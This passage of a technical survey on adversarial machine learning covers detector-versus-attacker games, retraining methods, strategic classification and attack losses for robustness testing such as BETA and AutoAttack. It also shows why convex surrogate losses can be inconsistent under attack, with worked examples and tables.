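When the defender moves first, choosing w with knowledge of how the attacker will respond, the game is called a Stackelberg game. When both move at once, the usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither side gains by changing only its own choice. In the example, the only equilibrium is w = 3 with the attack at 0, which is much worse for the defender than the outcome of moving first. If the attacker has a single best response and the defender predicts it correctly, moving first cannot hurt the defender, who could always commit to w = 3.

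In the third row, the defender does not anticipate the attacker's response. The attack at -2 is best caught with w = -5, but the attacker responds to that detector by moving to 8. An attack at 8 is best caught with w = 5, and the attacker responds to that by moving back to -2. The detector misses every attack, even though its loss on the latest collected data is close to the lowest possible after each retraining.

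Dalvi and colleagues saw a milder form of this cycle in their spam experiments. When spammers added innocent-looking words, those words became common in spam, and the next filter stopped counting them as evidence of legitimate mail. The spammers switched to other words, the first ones became rare in spam again, and the filter after that counted them as evidence of legitimate mail again. The filter's performance alternated between two values, and the game never reached an equilibrium.

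Adjusting the filter once to anticipate the spammer worked well. If the defender knows the spammer's strategy, the filter can calculate how likely an altered email is to be spam by adding up the probabilities of all the original spam emails that the spammer would turn into it. The adjusted filter missed 93 of the 481 altered emails, while the ordinary filter missed all 481, up from 94 before the attack. The adjusted filter also had no false alarms, compared with 2 for the ordinary filter. This is because spammers rarely send an email unaltered, so a legitimate email that resembles unaltered spam becomes less suspicious. When spammers could only replace words with synonyms, adjusting the filter reduced the misses from 408 to 164. The test conditions favoured the defender, who knew the spammer's costs exactly, while the spammer assumed that the filter was still the ordinary one. The results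 do not show how well the adjusted filter would work against an attacker who had studied it.

In 2011, Brückner and Scheffer generalized the detector-first version as the Stackelberg prediction game. The attacker's costs need not be the opposite of the defender's, as in the example above. Their model assumes that the attacker knows the detector fully and that the defender knows the attacker's costs and possible actions, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020). Brückner and others later modeled both sides acting at once and gave conditions under which a unique equilibrium exists. The detector-first version is more realistic for a deployed detector that attackers can probe.

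The defender's problem is also hard to solve because it contains the attacker's problem as a constraint, which makes it a bilevel optimisation problem. *Fast Algorithms for Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss* (2021) explains that such problems are NP-hard in general. Finding a Nash equilibrium can be harder still. Dalvi and colleagues prove that one always exists in a simplified spam game, where each alteration is either impossible or has the same cost, but computing it requires the exact probability of every possible email.

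### Retraining that keeps the old attacks

The cycle in the table depends on the defender forgetting earlier attacks. *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification* (Li, Vorobeychik and Chen, 2016) analyses RAD, a method that keeps them. RAD trains a detector, computes the attacker's response to it for every malicious training input, adds any new responses to the training set, and repeats until there are no new responses. It must eventually stop if the number of possible inputs is finite, and in the paper's experiments it took between 5 and 20 rounds.

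The stopping rule gives a guarantee. In the last round, the attacker's response to the final detector is already in the training set for every malicious input. The final training loss is a sum over the benign inputs, the original malicious inputs and all the attacks added so far. Losses are never negative, so removing everything except the benign inputs and the current responses can only lower the sum. What remains is the total loss that the final detector suffers under attack. Therefore

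lowest possible loss under attack ≤ loss of the final detector under attack ≤ final training loss.

Li, Vorobeychik and Chen state the outer inequality, which compares the first quantity with the last. The second inequality, from their proof, is more useful to a defender because it concerns the detector they actually have. If no detector in the class can handle all the old attacks at once, the final training loss will be high, so the defender will not be falsely reassured, as they would be if they retrained only on the latest attack.

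The bound sums losses, so it gets looser as attacks accumulate. Suppose RAD adds ten attacks for each malicious input and the final detector has a loss of 0.05 on each of the 11 versions. The bound then allows a loss of 0.55 per original input, which limits the miss rate at a threshold of 0.5 to 79%. Measuring the loss on the current responses alone gives 0.05, which limits the miss rate to 7.2%.

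Li, Vorobeychik and Chen warn that the guarantee fails if engineers reduce the weight of the added attacks, or delete some, to restore the original balance between malicious and benign inputs. It also fails if real attackers find better responses than the simulated attacker does, which is likely when finding the best response is NP-hard. For these cases they use a search that improves one feature at a time from several random starting points. They prove a weaker bound for it, with an extra term that depends on how often the search misses the best response. All of these bounds apply only to the training set.

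On emails from the company Enron, described by 30 yes-or-no features, RAD was nearly as good as an exact algorithm that minimises the loss under attack directly. The exact algorithm can handle only about 10 to 30 features. RAD can handle many more because it uses ordinary training in every round.

### Attackers who must keep their message

A simulated attacker can also be too strong. In the simultaneous game above, the attack became identical to a benign input, but a spam email identical to a legitimate one no longer advertises the spammer's product. *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation* (Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues, 2025) therefore requires the altered email to stay similar to the original. It uses a language model to convert each email into a vector and measures similarity by the cosine of the angle between the original and altered vectors, which is 1 when they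 point in the same direction.

In their example, the spam email "Your account has been compromised! Click here to recover it" becomes "Your account is in danger! Click here to fix it." The new email has a cosine similarity of 0.992 to the original, and the attacker's loss is 0.869, low enough to evade the filter. An unrestricted attacker would prefer a string of meaningless letters, which has a lower loss of 0.443. A minimum cosine similarity of 0.9 rules that string out because its similarity is 0.735.

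Their defender solves

minimise over w the largest F(w, X) among the X in S(w),

where F is the defender's loss and S(w) contains the altered data sets that are best for the attacker and similar enough to the originals. Several data sets can be equally good for the attacker, and the model assumes that the attacker picks the one that harms the defender most. This assumption makes it a pessimistic bilevel problem. Neither the attacker's problem nor the whole problem is convex, so their algorithm looks for points that satisfy the conditions for a local optimum and may not find the best w.

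The experiments tested the model on real data from later years instead of simulated attacks. The spam data were 68,338 emails from 1993 to 2006, and the fake-review data were a large collection of Amazon reviews. Each model was trained on the earliest 2,000 items in each dataset and tested separately on each later year. The restricted model and an earlier unrestricted one both beat ordinary logistic regression in every year. The restricted model did best most consistently on the reviews, where a version of Brückner and Scheffer's model struggled to beat ordinary training.

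This is useful evidence because real spammers produced the changes, but it probably overstates the advantage. Benfield and colleagues tried several similarity limits and sizes for the attacker's sample, and reported the best classifier for each test year. A defender would have to choose these settings before seeing that year's data. On the reviews, classifiers trained the ordinary way did not get worse over time, and Benfield and colleagues suggest the fake reviewers may have changed their strategy less. If so, the gains on the reviews may have little to do with anticipating attackers.

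### Strategic classification and its hinge loss

People also change their inputs without malice, for example when they tailor an application to a college's admission rule. *Strategic Classification* (2015) studies this case and notes that it is usually not a zero-sum game, because both sides benefit when a good college admits a good student. The mathematics is close to that of detection, and work on this problem has produced a surrogate loss that includes people's response to the classifier.

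Suppose the detector is linear with weights w, and an attacker can move an input by a distance of up to epsilon but moves it no further than necessary. Applying the hinge loss to the input after the move fails for the same reason as the 0-1 loss. Let epsilon be 2 and let w have length 1, so that the attacker can lower the score by up to 2. Malicious inputs that start with scores of 0.3 and 1.9 both end up at 0, just past the detector, and have a hinge loss of 1. An input that starts at 2.5 cannot get past, so it stays where it is and has a loss of 0. For positive starting scores, the loss is flat at 1 until it drops to 0 at a score of 2, so gradient descent has no slope to use on either side of the drop.

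Levanon and Rosenfeld's solution, in *Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives* (2022), is to subtract the largest possible move instead of the actual one. For a malicious input whose sender wants it to pass as benign, their strategic hinge becomes

max(0, 1 - f(x) + epsilon‖w‖),

where ‖w‖ is the length of w. The three inputs now have losses of 2.7, 1.1 and 0.5, so training pushes all of their scores up. The loss is also the largest hinge loss within distance epsilon of x, which means that for a linear detector the formula replaces the whole attack in adversarial training.

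This version is convex in the weights, because ‖w‖ is convex and has a positive sign. For a qualified applicant who moves towards the correct decision, the sign is negative and the loss is not convex. In both cases the strategic hinge is an upper bound on the 0-1 loss after the move. Levanon and Rosenfeld's original guarantee for new data contained an error, which *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* corrected. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) proves a tighter version. In both papers, the error rate after the move is at most the average strategic hinge on n training examples plus a term proportional to 1/√n.

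All of this requires the defender to know epsilon. With epsilon = 2 and ‖w‖ = 1, the strategic hinge is 0 for a malicious input with a score of 3, but an attacker who can move the input by 3.1 can still evade the detector. *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* instead trains against the worst case over a set of possible movement costs. It proves that a linear classifier trained once this way can still have a guarantee, as long as the true cost is in the set.

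## Should the simulated attacker maximise the loss that the defender minimises?

In Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, the attacker maximises the same cross-entropy that the defender minimises. Robey and colleagues argue that only the defender should use it. Minimising an upper bound on the 0-1 loss helps the defender, because errors are rare when the bound is low, but maximising the bound doesn't necessarily produce an error, because it can be high at an input that the classifier still gets right.

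Their example is for a classifier with K classes, and the figures below take K = 10. A classifier with several classes computes a score for each, converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and picks the class with the largest. Suppose an attacker can choose between two altered versions of an input:

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the true class | 0.11 | 0.49 |
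| Largest probability of a wrong class | 0.10 | 0.51 |
| Cross-entropy | 2.21 | 0.71 |
| Error? | no | yes |

An attacker who maximises cross-entropy picks version A and fails, although version B would have worked.

With K classes, the classifier is certainly right if it gives the true class a probability above 1/2, which corresponds to a cross-entropy below ln 2 (0.69). It is certainly wrong if that probability is below 1/K, because some other class must then have more than 1/K. This corresponds to a cross-entropy above ln K, which is 2.30 for ten classes. When the loss is between ln 2 and ln K, the classifier may be right or wrong. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times on single inputs and found similar final losses, but with ten classes, similar losses do not rule out that one restart found an error the others missed.

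Robey and colleagues give a second example in which the attacker can reach both versions of the input, which the table does not show for any real classifier. An input has two features, x1 and x2, and the scores for the three classes are -x2, -x1 and x1. The input starts at (0, -1), where the scores are 1, 0 and 0, and its true class is the first. The attacker can move it by up to 0.8. Cross-entropy is highest at (0, -0.2), where the scores are 0.2, 0 and 0 and the loss is 0.97, but the classifier is still right. Moving the same distance diagonally, to (0.57, -0.43), gives scores of 0.43, -0.57 and 0.57. The loss is only 0.92, but the third class now has the highest score, so the classifier is wrong. The first move narrows the gap to both wrong classes equally, but the attacker needs to overtake the true class with only one of them.

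Robey and colleagues have the attacker maximise the negative margin, the score of a wrong class minus the score of the true class, over all wrong classes and all allowed inputs. The negative margin is positive exactly when the wrong class outscores the true one, so if the classifier gets any allowed input wrong, it also gets the maximising input wrong. This holds for any classifier, but a gradient search on a neural network may not find the maximum.

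They also claim that using a surrogate in adversarial training "voids all guarantees" on robustness, which is too strong if the attacker finds the exact maximum. Let x_m be the allowed input with the largest negative margin and x_c the one with the largest cross-entropy. Then

0-1 loss at x_m ≤ (cross-entropy at x_m)/ln 2 ≤ (cross-entropy at x_c)/ln 2.

The first quantity is the worst 0-1 loss in the attack set, so a defender who gets the largest cross-entropy close to zero still has a low robust error. The bound based on x_m is tighter. The main danger is in testing, where a defender who counts errors only at x_c can underestimate the robust error, and in the three-class example would count none.

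### With two classes, the worst inputs coincide

In a two-class detector, the cross-entropy of a malicious input falls as its score rises, so the input with the highest cross-entropy in an attack set is the one with the lowest score. If the detector misses any allowed input, it misses that one. For benign inputs, the highest-scoring input has the highest cross-entropy, and it is a false alarm if any allowed input is. Version A in the table cannot occur with two classes, because a probability of 0.11 for the true class leaves 0.89 for the other.

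Robey and colleagues' argument therefore does not apply to a detector like Liu and colleagues' text filter, as long as each input has its own fixed attack set and the attacker finds the exact maximum. The argument can apply to a detector that sorts inputs into benign files and several families of malware.

The attack set has to be fixed because the choice of loss matters again once moving is penalised. The previous section's attacker starts at x = 3, faces a score of wx and incurs a penalty of (x-3)²/2. At w = 1.5, an attacker who wants a low score moves to 1.5. One who maximises cross-entropy minus the same penalty moves only to 2.98, because the loss is almost flat at a score of 4.5. A detector trained against the second attacker would therefore be poorly prepared for the first.

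### Attacks that stall before they reach the worst input

The loss affects how well a gradient search finds the worst input. For a malicious input, the slope of cross-entropy with respect to the features is -(1-p) times the slope of the score, where p is the detector's predicted probability that the input is malicious. When the detector catches the input confidently, 1-p is tiny, for example 0.0067 at a score of 5.

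The version of PGD in the previous section mostly avoids this problem because it uses only the sign of each slope. For a two-class detector, it takes the same steps whether the attacker maximises cross-entropy or minimises the score, provided 1-p does not round to zero.

The simulated attacker sometimes cannot maximise the defender's loss. In *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors*, Yu and Xu calculate when the gradient of cross-entropy becomes exactly zero for a correctly classified input. This happens when the gap between the two highest scores exceeds about 16.6 if numbers are stored in half precision, 103 in single precision and 744 in double precision. In a two-class detector, the gap is the size of f(x). A zero gradient gives PGD no direction to move in, so the input stays where it is and the detector appears robust. In one defence that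 Yu and Xu examined, most of the gaps were large enough for this to happen. A defender could cause the problem by accident, since multiplying every score by 1,000 changes no decision at a threshold of 0 but can stop the attack from working.

Attacking the scores directly avoids the problem. The Carlini-Wagner loss is the highest wrong-class score minus the true-class score. With two classes and a malicious input, it is -f(x), and its slope does not fade as the detector becomes more confident. The difference-of-logits ratio (DLR), which needs at least three classes, divides this loss by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so that multiplying all scores by a constant has no effect. Yu and Xu object that both losses ignore most of the scores. On a network whose robustness had been overestimated mainly because of numerical errors, they found that attacks grew stronger as more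 of the scores entered the gradient. Their own loss keeps all the scores and rescales them before computing cross-entropy. Their objection does not apply to a two-class detector, which has no other scores to ignore.

In *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, Mianjy and Arora propose a different attack loss for two classes. They reflect cross-entropy about the origin, which turns ln(1+exp(-m)) into -ln(1+exp(m)). For a malicious input this equals ln(1-p), so the attacker maximises the log-probability of the wrong label instead of minimising that of the right one. The reflected loss is never above the 0-1 loss. It also falls as the score rises, so the worst input is the same as under cross-entropy. However, its slope with respect to the score is -p instead of -(1-p), so it is 148 times as steep at a score of 5.

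They tested the effect on a small network trained in the ordinary way to tell handwritten zeros from ones. The table gives its error rate under four attacks.

| Attack | Cross-entropy | Reflected loss |
|---|---|---|
| One step, sign of the gradient (FGSM) | 23.6% | 23.6% |
| Several steps, sign of the gradient | 28.6% | 28.6% |
| PGD, each pixel within 0.1 | 3.3% | 28.6% |
| PGD, total distance within 2 | 0.3% | 25.6% |

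The choice of loss made no difference to the two attacks that use only signs. In the last row, a tester who used cross-entropy would have concluded that the network was almost perfectly robust, although an attacker with the same distance limit could fool it on a quarter of the images. Since the worst input is the same under both losses, the whole difference comes from the search for it.

The reflected loss is also concave in the score (its curve bends downwards), which makes the attack easier to analyse. Mianjy and Arora use this to prove that adversarial training works for a class of two-layer networks. They assume that a plane separates the two classes with every input at least a distance d from it, where d is larger than epsilon, and they acknowledge that such data does not require a neural network. The number of weight updates needed to reach a robust error of about δ grows in proportion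 to 1/((d-epsilon)²δ²), and the number of attack steps needed for each update grows as epsilon²/δ. Unless the network is linear, this error includes only attacks that push the score past the threshold by some minimum amount.

### When many inputs share one budget

The mismatch returns for two-class detectors when an attacker must divide limited effort among many inputs. For example, a fraud ring might be able to afford only a limited number of fake transactions to make its accounts look genuine. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (2021) studies such attackers on graphs, which are sets of items joined by links. The attacker can change a limited number of links and wants the classifier to mislabel as many items as possible.

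Suppose ten malicious inputs each score 1, an eleventh scores 20, and the attacker can lower the scores by 11 points in total. The table compares three ways of using those points. The last four columns give the total rise in the attacker's objective over all eleven inputs.

| Use of the 11 points | Misses | Cross-entropy | Minus the score | Reflected loss | tanh(-f) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on one input that scores 1 | 1 | 9.69 | 11 | 1.31 | 1.76 |
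| 1.1 on each of the ten that score 1 | 10 | 4.31 | 11 | 6.69 | 8.61 |
| All on the input that scores 20 | 0 | 0.00 | 11 | 11.00 | 0.00 |

Maximising cross-entropy favours the first option because the loss keeps rising as the detector becomes more confident in its mistake, even though a confident miss counts the same as any other. The plain score does not distinguish the three options. The reflected loss is steepest where the score is highest, so maximising it puts all the effort into the one input that the attacker cannot get past the detector.

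*Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* requires a loss in this setting to level off for confident mistakes and to be steepest near the decision boundary. It proposes the hyperbolic tangent of the negative margin, which for a malicious input in a two-class detector is tanh(-f). This loss lies between -1 and 1 and changes fastest at a score of 0. It is the only objective in the table that ranks the second option first, but it is still an approximation. If the attacker can divide the points in any way, total tanh(-f) is highest when eight of the ten scores fall to -0.375, which produces eight misses instead of ten.

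A simpler fix is to compute cross-entropy only over the items that the classifier still gets right. This made a greedy attack, which makes one change at a time, more than 200% stronger, but it hardly improved PGD. PGD can exceed the budget at each step and then has to scale its changes back. This masked loss gives no weight to items that are already misclassified, so PGD does nothing to preserve the changes that caused the errors, and the classifier can get those items right again once the changes are scaled back.

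### Training with two objectives

Robey and colleagues built their argument into a training method called BETA adversarial training, after its attack, the "best targeted attack". For each training input, it works as follows:

1. For each wrong class, run a gradient search for the allowed input that maximises that class's score minus the true class's score.
2. Keep the altered input for which this difference is largest.
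3. Change the weights to lower the cross-entropy at that input.

The attacker therefore maximises the negative margin and the defender minimises cross-entropy. Since their objectives differ, the game is no longer zero-sum.

The separate searches in step 1 take a lot of computation, but an attack that targets only the most likely wrong class can fail. Mianjy and Arora give an example with scores 2x1, x1 and 10x2, an input at (1, 0) and an attacker who can move it by 0.3. The second class is the most likely wrong class, with a score of 1 to the first class's 2, but no allowed move puts it ahead. The third class starts at 0 but overtakes the first, with a score of 3, when the attacker moves the input to (1, 0.3).

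With two classes there is only one wrong class, so step 1 lowers the score of a malicious input. BETA training is then the same algorithm as ordinary adversarial training, provided the search uses the signs of the slopes and the gradient is not numerically zero.

Their main experiments, from 2023, trained ResNet-18, a moderately large network, on CIFAR10, which has ten classes. The attacker could change each colour value by at most 8, as in the tests by Mądry and colleagues. Both training methods used ten attack steps. They saved copies of each network during training, and the table gives the accuracy of the best copy, chosen on held-out data, and of the last.

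| Attack in testing | Standard, best | Standard, last | BETA, best | BETA, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 83.2% | 85.4% | 85.3% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 46.7% | 39.9% | 45.7% | 45.4% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 45.9% | 39.5% | 45.2% | 45.0% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 43.6% | 40.2% | 44.5% | 44.4% |
| APGD (PGD with automatic step sizes) | 44.4% | 42.6% | 44.3% | 44.1% |

Under the BETA attack, BETA training gave accuracy 4.2 percentage points higher than standard training at the end of training, but only 0.9 points higher at the best saved copy. At the best copy, standard training did better under both versions of PGD, and the two methods were nearly equal under APGD. The results have no error bars, and with 10,000 test photographs the sampling error on each figure is about 0.5 points. A defender who stops training at the right time therefore gains little or no robustness from BETA, although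 BETA's accuracy without an attack was 1.7 points higher.

BETA also takes more computation. With ten classes it runs nine searches for every training image, where standard training runs one, and Robey and colleagues describe it as significantly more resource-intensive.

### Robust overfitting

The drop in the "Standard, last" column is called robust overfitting. Accuracy under attack on new data peaks soon after the first planned cut in the learning rate, then falls as training continues. *On achieving optimal adversarial test error* (2023) notes that error under attack on the training data keeps falling during this phase. The usual remedy is to stop training early.

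Robey and colleagues conclude that robust overfitting results from giving the attacker the wrong objective. In their experiments on this network and data set, BETA training with ten steps largely avoided it. With 20 steps, there was still some overfitting, though less than in standard training. Accuracy fell from 46.9% at the best copy to 45.9% at the last under the BETA attack, and from 50.0% to 48.7% under ten-step PGD.

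The experiment does not isolate the cause, because BETA changes the attacker's objective and also runs nine searches per image, keeping the strongest result. Either change might reduce overfitting. A mismatch between loss and error would not, by itself, explain why performance under attack keeps improving on the training data while it gets worse on new data. That pattern suggests the network is fitting peculiarities of its training examples. Bennouna, Lucas and Van Parys (2023) give a competing theoretical explanation of the overfitting.

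Mianjy and Arora came closer to changing the objective alone. They trained networks on CIFAR10 with and without the reflected loss, aiming the reflected attack at the most likely wrong class, and found no significant difference. With 16 attack steps and the usual limit of 8, for example, accuracy under attack was 48.8% with the reflected loss and 48.9% without it. But they trained for only 20 passes through the data, and the decline Robey and colleagues observed began after about 100, so this comparison provides little evidence about robust overfitting.

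On the zeros and ones, the reflected loss did help in training. Under the strongest distance-limited attack, the error rate was 25.6% for the original network, 3.4% after training on ordinary PGD attacks and 0.8% after training on reflected ones. Training on the ordinary attacks helped even though they had found almost no errors in the original network. Mianjy and Arora infer that adversarial training can succeed without a strong attack.

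Two-class problems would better test Robey and colleagues' explanation. In these problems, cross-entropy and the negative margin have the same worst input, so any robust overfitting under a sign-based attack must have another cause.

### AutoAttack and the current standings

The case for a different objective is stronger in testing than in training. On CIFAR10, the best copy of the standard network scored 46.7% under ten-step PGD but 43.6% under ten-step BETA, so PGD overestimated its robustness by at least three points. Part of that difference may come from BETA's nine searches per image.

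The usual benchmark for such tests is AutoAttack, which *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced. It combines four attacks with fixed settings:

- APGD on cross-entropy
- APGD on the DLR loss
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error
- Square Attack, which does not use gradients

An input counts towards a classifier's score only if all four attacks fail on it. Using all four guards against the weaknesses of any single loss, because attacks with similar success rates often succeed on different inputs.

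Robey and colleagues compared BETA with AutoAttack on nine published networks. Accuracy under BETA was 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points higher than under AutoAttack (3 to 17 photographs out of 10,000), and BETA was about five times as fast on average. This supports attacking one wrong class at a time, but not BETA in particular, because a targeted version of APGD, with the same 30 steps and a single start, came at least as close to AutoAttack on all nine networks.

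The most robust of those nine networks was 70.69% accurate under AutoAttack. By April 2026 it was fifth on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack. The leader, a network published in 2024, was 73.71% accurate under attack and 93.68% accurate without one. A network trained by the method of Mądry and colleagues is listed at 44.04% under attack. All five top networks were trained on at least 50 million synthetic images or built on a network that was. None of the leaderboard's entries comes from Robey and colleagues.

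AutoAttack can overestimate robustness too, so RobustBench also lists the lowest accuracy that anyone has demonstrated. One defence adds a block based on differential equations to an existing network. Its accuracy was 71.28% under AutoAttack alone, but fell to 64.20% when testers crafted attacks on the original network and applied them to the defended one.

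## Why can convex losses fail once inputs can be moved?

With two classes, the defender and the simulated attacker can use the same loss, provided the attacker finds the exact maximum. The defender then minimises the robust surrogate risk, which is the average, over inputs, of the largest surrogate loss within each input's attack set. On fixed data, as a detector's cross-entropy approaches its lowest possible value, so does its error rate. The robust surrogate risk and the robust error are not related in this way for cross-entropy or any other convex loss. For some distributions of inputs, a detector can come arbitrarily close to the lowest robust surrogate risk and still be wrong on every input under attack.

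### A condition that no convex loss meets

Frank and Niles-Weed (2023), in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, found exactly which losses avoid this. They let the attacker move any input by up to epsilon, and they let f be any function. They also assume that the loss φ is continuous and never negative, that it never rises as the margin grows, and that it approaches 0 for large margins. Such a loss is consistent for the robust error exactly when

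infimum over a of [φ(a) + φ(-a)]/2 < φ(0),

where the infimum is the lowest value that the average reaches or approaches. The average is the conditional risk of the score a at an input with eta = 1/2. So the condition requires that, when an input is equally likely to be malicious or benign, some score has a lower expected loss than a score of 0.

Jensen's inequality rules this out for every convex loss in one line:

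[φ(a) + φ(-a)]/2 ≥ φ((a - a)/2) = φ(0).

| Loss | φ(0) | Infimum of [φ(a) + φ(-a)]/2 | Consistent on fixed data? | Consistent under attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 1 | 1 | yes | no |
| Logistic (cross-entropy) | 0.693 | 0.693 | yes | no |
| Exponential | 1 | 1 | yes | no |
| Sigmoid, 1/(1+exp(m)) | 0.5 | 0.5 | yes | no |
| Ramp, min(1, max(0, 1-m)) | 1 | 0.5 | yes | yes |

A convex loss can fail when an attacker moves the inputs, even if it has a linear bound on fixed data. The hinge loss and the smooth loss of Cao and colleagues are both convex and have such a bound.

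Giving up convexity is not enough either. The sigmoid loss is not convex, but its values at a and -a always add up to 1, so no score does better than a score of 0. Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification*, reject the ramp loss for the same reason, but their ramp is symmetric about margin 0. The ramp in the table meets the condition because it only starts to fall at margin 0.

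The condition concerns scores near 0 because the decision can change there with little change in the loss. On fixed data, an input with eta = 1/2 has an expected error of 1/2 whether or not the detector flags it, so the loss can leave its score near 0 without increasing the error. Under attack, the error also depends on whether the scores around the input have the same sign. If a malicious input can move to a score just below 0, and a benign input at the same place can move to a score just above 0, the detector is wrong about both. A convex loss hardly penalises this because all the margins are close to 0. Frank and Niles-Weed prove that their condition holds exactly when the best scores, for every eta, stay at least some fixed distance from 0. For the ramp loss in the table, that distance is 1.

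Their proof that the condition is sufficient has three steps:

1. An attacker who has to move the inputs before seeing the detector can force the same surrogate risk as one who moves them afterwards. The best plan for the first attacker is a fixed distribution of moved inputs.
2. If a detector's robust surrogate risk approaches the minimum, its ordinary surrogate risk on that fixed distribution does too. The fixed-data theory then applies, so its error rate on those moved inputs also approaches the minimum.
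3. The attacker cannot cause many more errors by choosing other inputs. Near the minimum, the largest loss in almost every attack set is close to the loss at the moved input. If the score there is well above 0, the lowest score that a malicious input can reach is above 0 as well.

The third step fails with a convex loss because the score at the moved input may be so close to 0 that the worst score in the attack set has the opposite sign but almost the same loss.

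### The counterexample

Meunier and colleagues were the first to prove that no convex loss is consistent under attack. Their proof places all the inputs at a single point. Frank describes a version in which they are spread over a ball.

Suppose half of the inputs are malicious and half benign, and both classes are uniformly distributed on a ball of radius epsilon. Then eta is 1/2 everywhere. The best possible robust error is also 1/2, which a detector achieves by flagging everything or nothing. Now give every input a score of 1/n, except for the centre of the ball, which gets -1/n.

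Every malicious input is within epsilon of the centre, so the attacker can move it there, where it scores -1/n and is missed. Every benign input can score 1/n, which is a false alarm. The robust error is therefore 1. The worst-case margin of every input is -1/n, so the robust surrogate risk is φ(-1/n).

The lowest possible robust surrogate risk is φ(0), because the conditional risk at eta = 1/2 is at least φ(0) even without an attacker. A detector that scores everything 0 achieves this minimum. The excess risk is φ(-1/n) - φ(0), which shrinks to zero as n grows. For the logistic loss with n = 100, it is 0.698 - 0.693 = 0.005.

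On fixed data, an excess logistic loss of 0.005 limits the excess error to 0.10. Under attack, the excess error in this example is 0.50, and lowering the excess loss does not reduce it.

| n | Excess logistic loss under attack | Largest excess error for this excess loss on fixed data | Excess robust error in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.051 | 32.0% | 50% |
| 100 | 0.0050 | 10.0% | 50% |
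| 1,000 | 0.00050 | 3.2% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 0.000050 | 1.0% | 50% |

Without an attacker, these scores would not increase the error. The centre has probability zero, so the detector flags essentially every input and is wrong half the time, as any detector would be on this data.

The example is consistent with the simpler upper bound on errors, which uses the loss itself instead of the excess loss. The robust cross-entropy here is about 0.698, and dividing it by ln 2 gives slightly more than 1, so the bound allows an error rate of 100%. The example violates the guarantee based on excess loss, which is meant for data on which no detector can reach a low loss.

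The exact minimiser of the surrogate also has the best possible robust error, 1/2, because it scores every input 0 and flags nothing. Frank and Niles-Weed point out that on fixed data it is enough to check whether every exact minimiser of the surrogate risk also minimises the error. This check is not enough under attack, because detectors whose surrogate risk is only close to the minimum can behave quite differently. These detectors matter to a defender because training gets close to the minimum at best.

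### When only malicious inputs move

In the theorem and the example, benign inputs move as well, whereas in a text filter only the attacker's sentences do. The following derivation, which is separate from the published theorem, shows that the failure remains when only the attacker's inputs move.

Suppose the ball and the scores stay the same, but each benign input's attack set contains only itself. A malicious input still moves to the centre, where its score is -1/n and the detector misses it. A benign input stays where it is and scores 1/n (unless it lies at the centre, which has probability zero), so it is a false alarm. The robust error is again 1. The best possible robust error is still 1/2, because flagging everything catches every malicious input and is wrong only on the benign half. The robust surrogate risk is again φ(-1/n), and its minimum is still φ(0), so the excess logistic loss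 for n = 100 is 0.005 as before.

This detector raises an alarm on every benign input, and every attacker can reach the one point where it raises no alarm. The signs matter more here than in the original example, because a score of -1/n everywhere except 1/n at the centre would classify the benign inputs correctly and give a robust error of 1/2. Frank and Niles-Weed use these reversed signs in their version, which works because their benign inputs can move.

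The derivation shows that a convex loss can still fail, but not that every loss meeting their condition still works. Their proof extends to other kinds of attack set that satisfy a similar duality theorem. Extending it to attack sets that depend on the label would require proving such a theorem for them.

Weighting misses and false alarms differently does not fix the problem, but it changes where the problem arises. Suppose that 1% of the inputs are malicious, a miss counts 99 times as much as a false alarm, and both classes are again uniform on the ball. Flagging everything and flagging nothing both give an average weighted error of 0.99 per input. The scores with the gap at the centre give 1.98, but for n = 100 their weighted logistic loss is only 0.01 above the minimum. In general, the failure arises at the value of eta where flagging and not flagging have the same expected weighted error,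 and unequal weights move that value away from 1/2.

### Linear detectors

For a linear detector f(x) = w·x, where w has length 1, the attacker does best by moving the input straight towards the side where the detector is wrong, which lowers the margin by epsilon. Bao and colleagues use this to show that the robust 0-1 loss is 1 if the margin is at most epsilon and 0 otherwise. This is the ordinary 0-1 loss shifted to the right by epsilon.

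The cost of a score a at a single input is then easy to list:

| Score | Expected robust 0-1 loss |
|---|---|
| a above epsilon | 1 - eta |
| a between -epsilon and epsilon | 1 |
| a below -epsilon | eta |

A good surrogate must keep scores out of the middle band, where the detector is wrong about both classes. Cross-entropy does not do this when eta is close to 1/2. If eta = 0.52, the score with the lowest conditional risk is ln(0.52/0.48), or 0.08. For an attacker with epsilon = 0.1, that score is inside the band, so the expected robust 0-1 loss is 1 instead of the 0.48 that a score above 0.1 would give. For this epsilon, the same happens whenever eta is between about 0.475 and 0.525.

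Shifting a convex surrogate by epsilon leaves it convex, so at eta = 1/2 a score of 0 still has the lowest conditional risk. The strategic hinge from strategic classification is a hinge shifted this way when w has length 1. It remains an upper bound on the robust error, but Bao and colleagues prove that no convex loss is calibrated for linear detectors under attack.

In one example, the best linear classifier is fitted to the same data under two losses, a shifted hinge, which is convex, and a shifted ramp, which is not. The attacker can move each input by up to 0.1. Under the hinge, 10.4% of the inputs lie within 0.1 of the decision boundary, compared with 1.2% under the ramp. The hinge classifier makes fewer errors on unmoved inputs, but the ramp classifier makes fewer under attack.

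These percentages are not robust error rates, because they leave out misclassified inputs that are far from the boundary. The robust error exceeds the ordinary error by at most these amounts, 1.2 percentage points for the ramp classifier and 10.4 for the hinge classifier. This is only one example, so it shows that the effect can be large but not how often it is.

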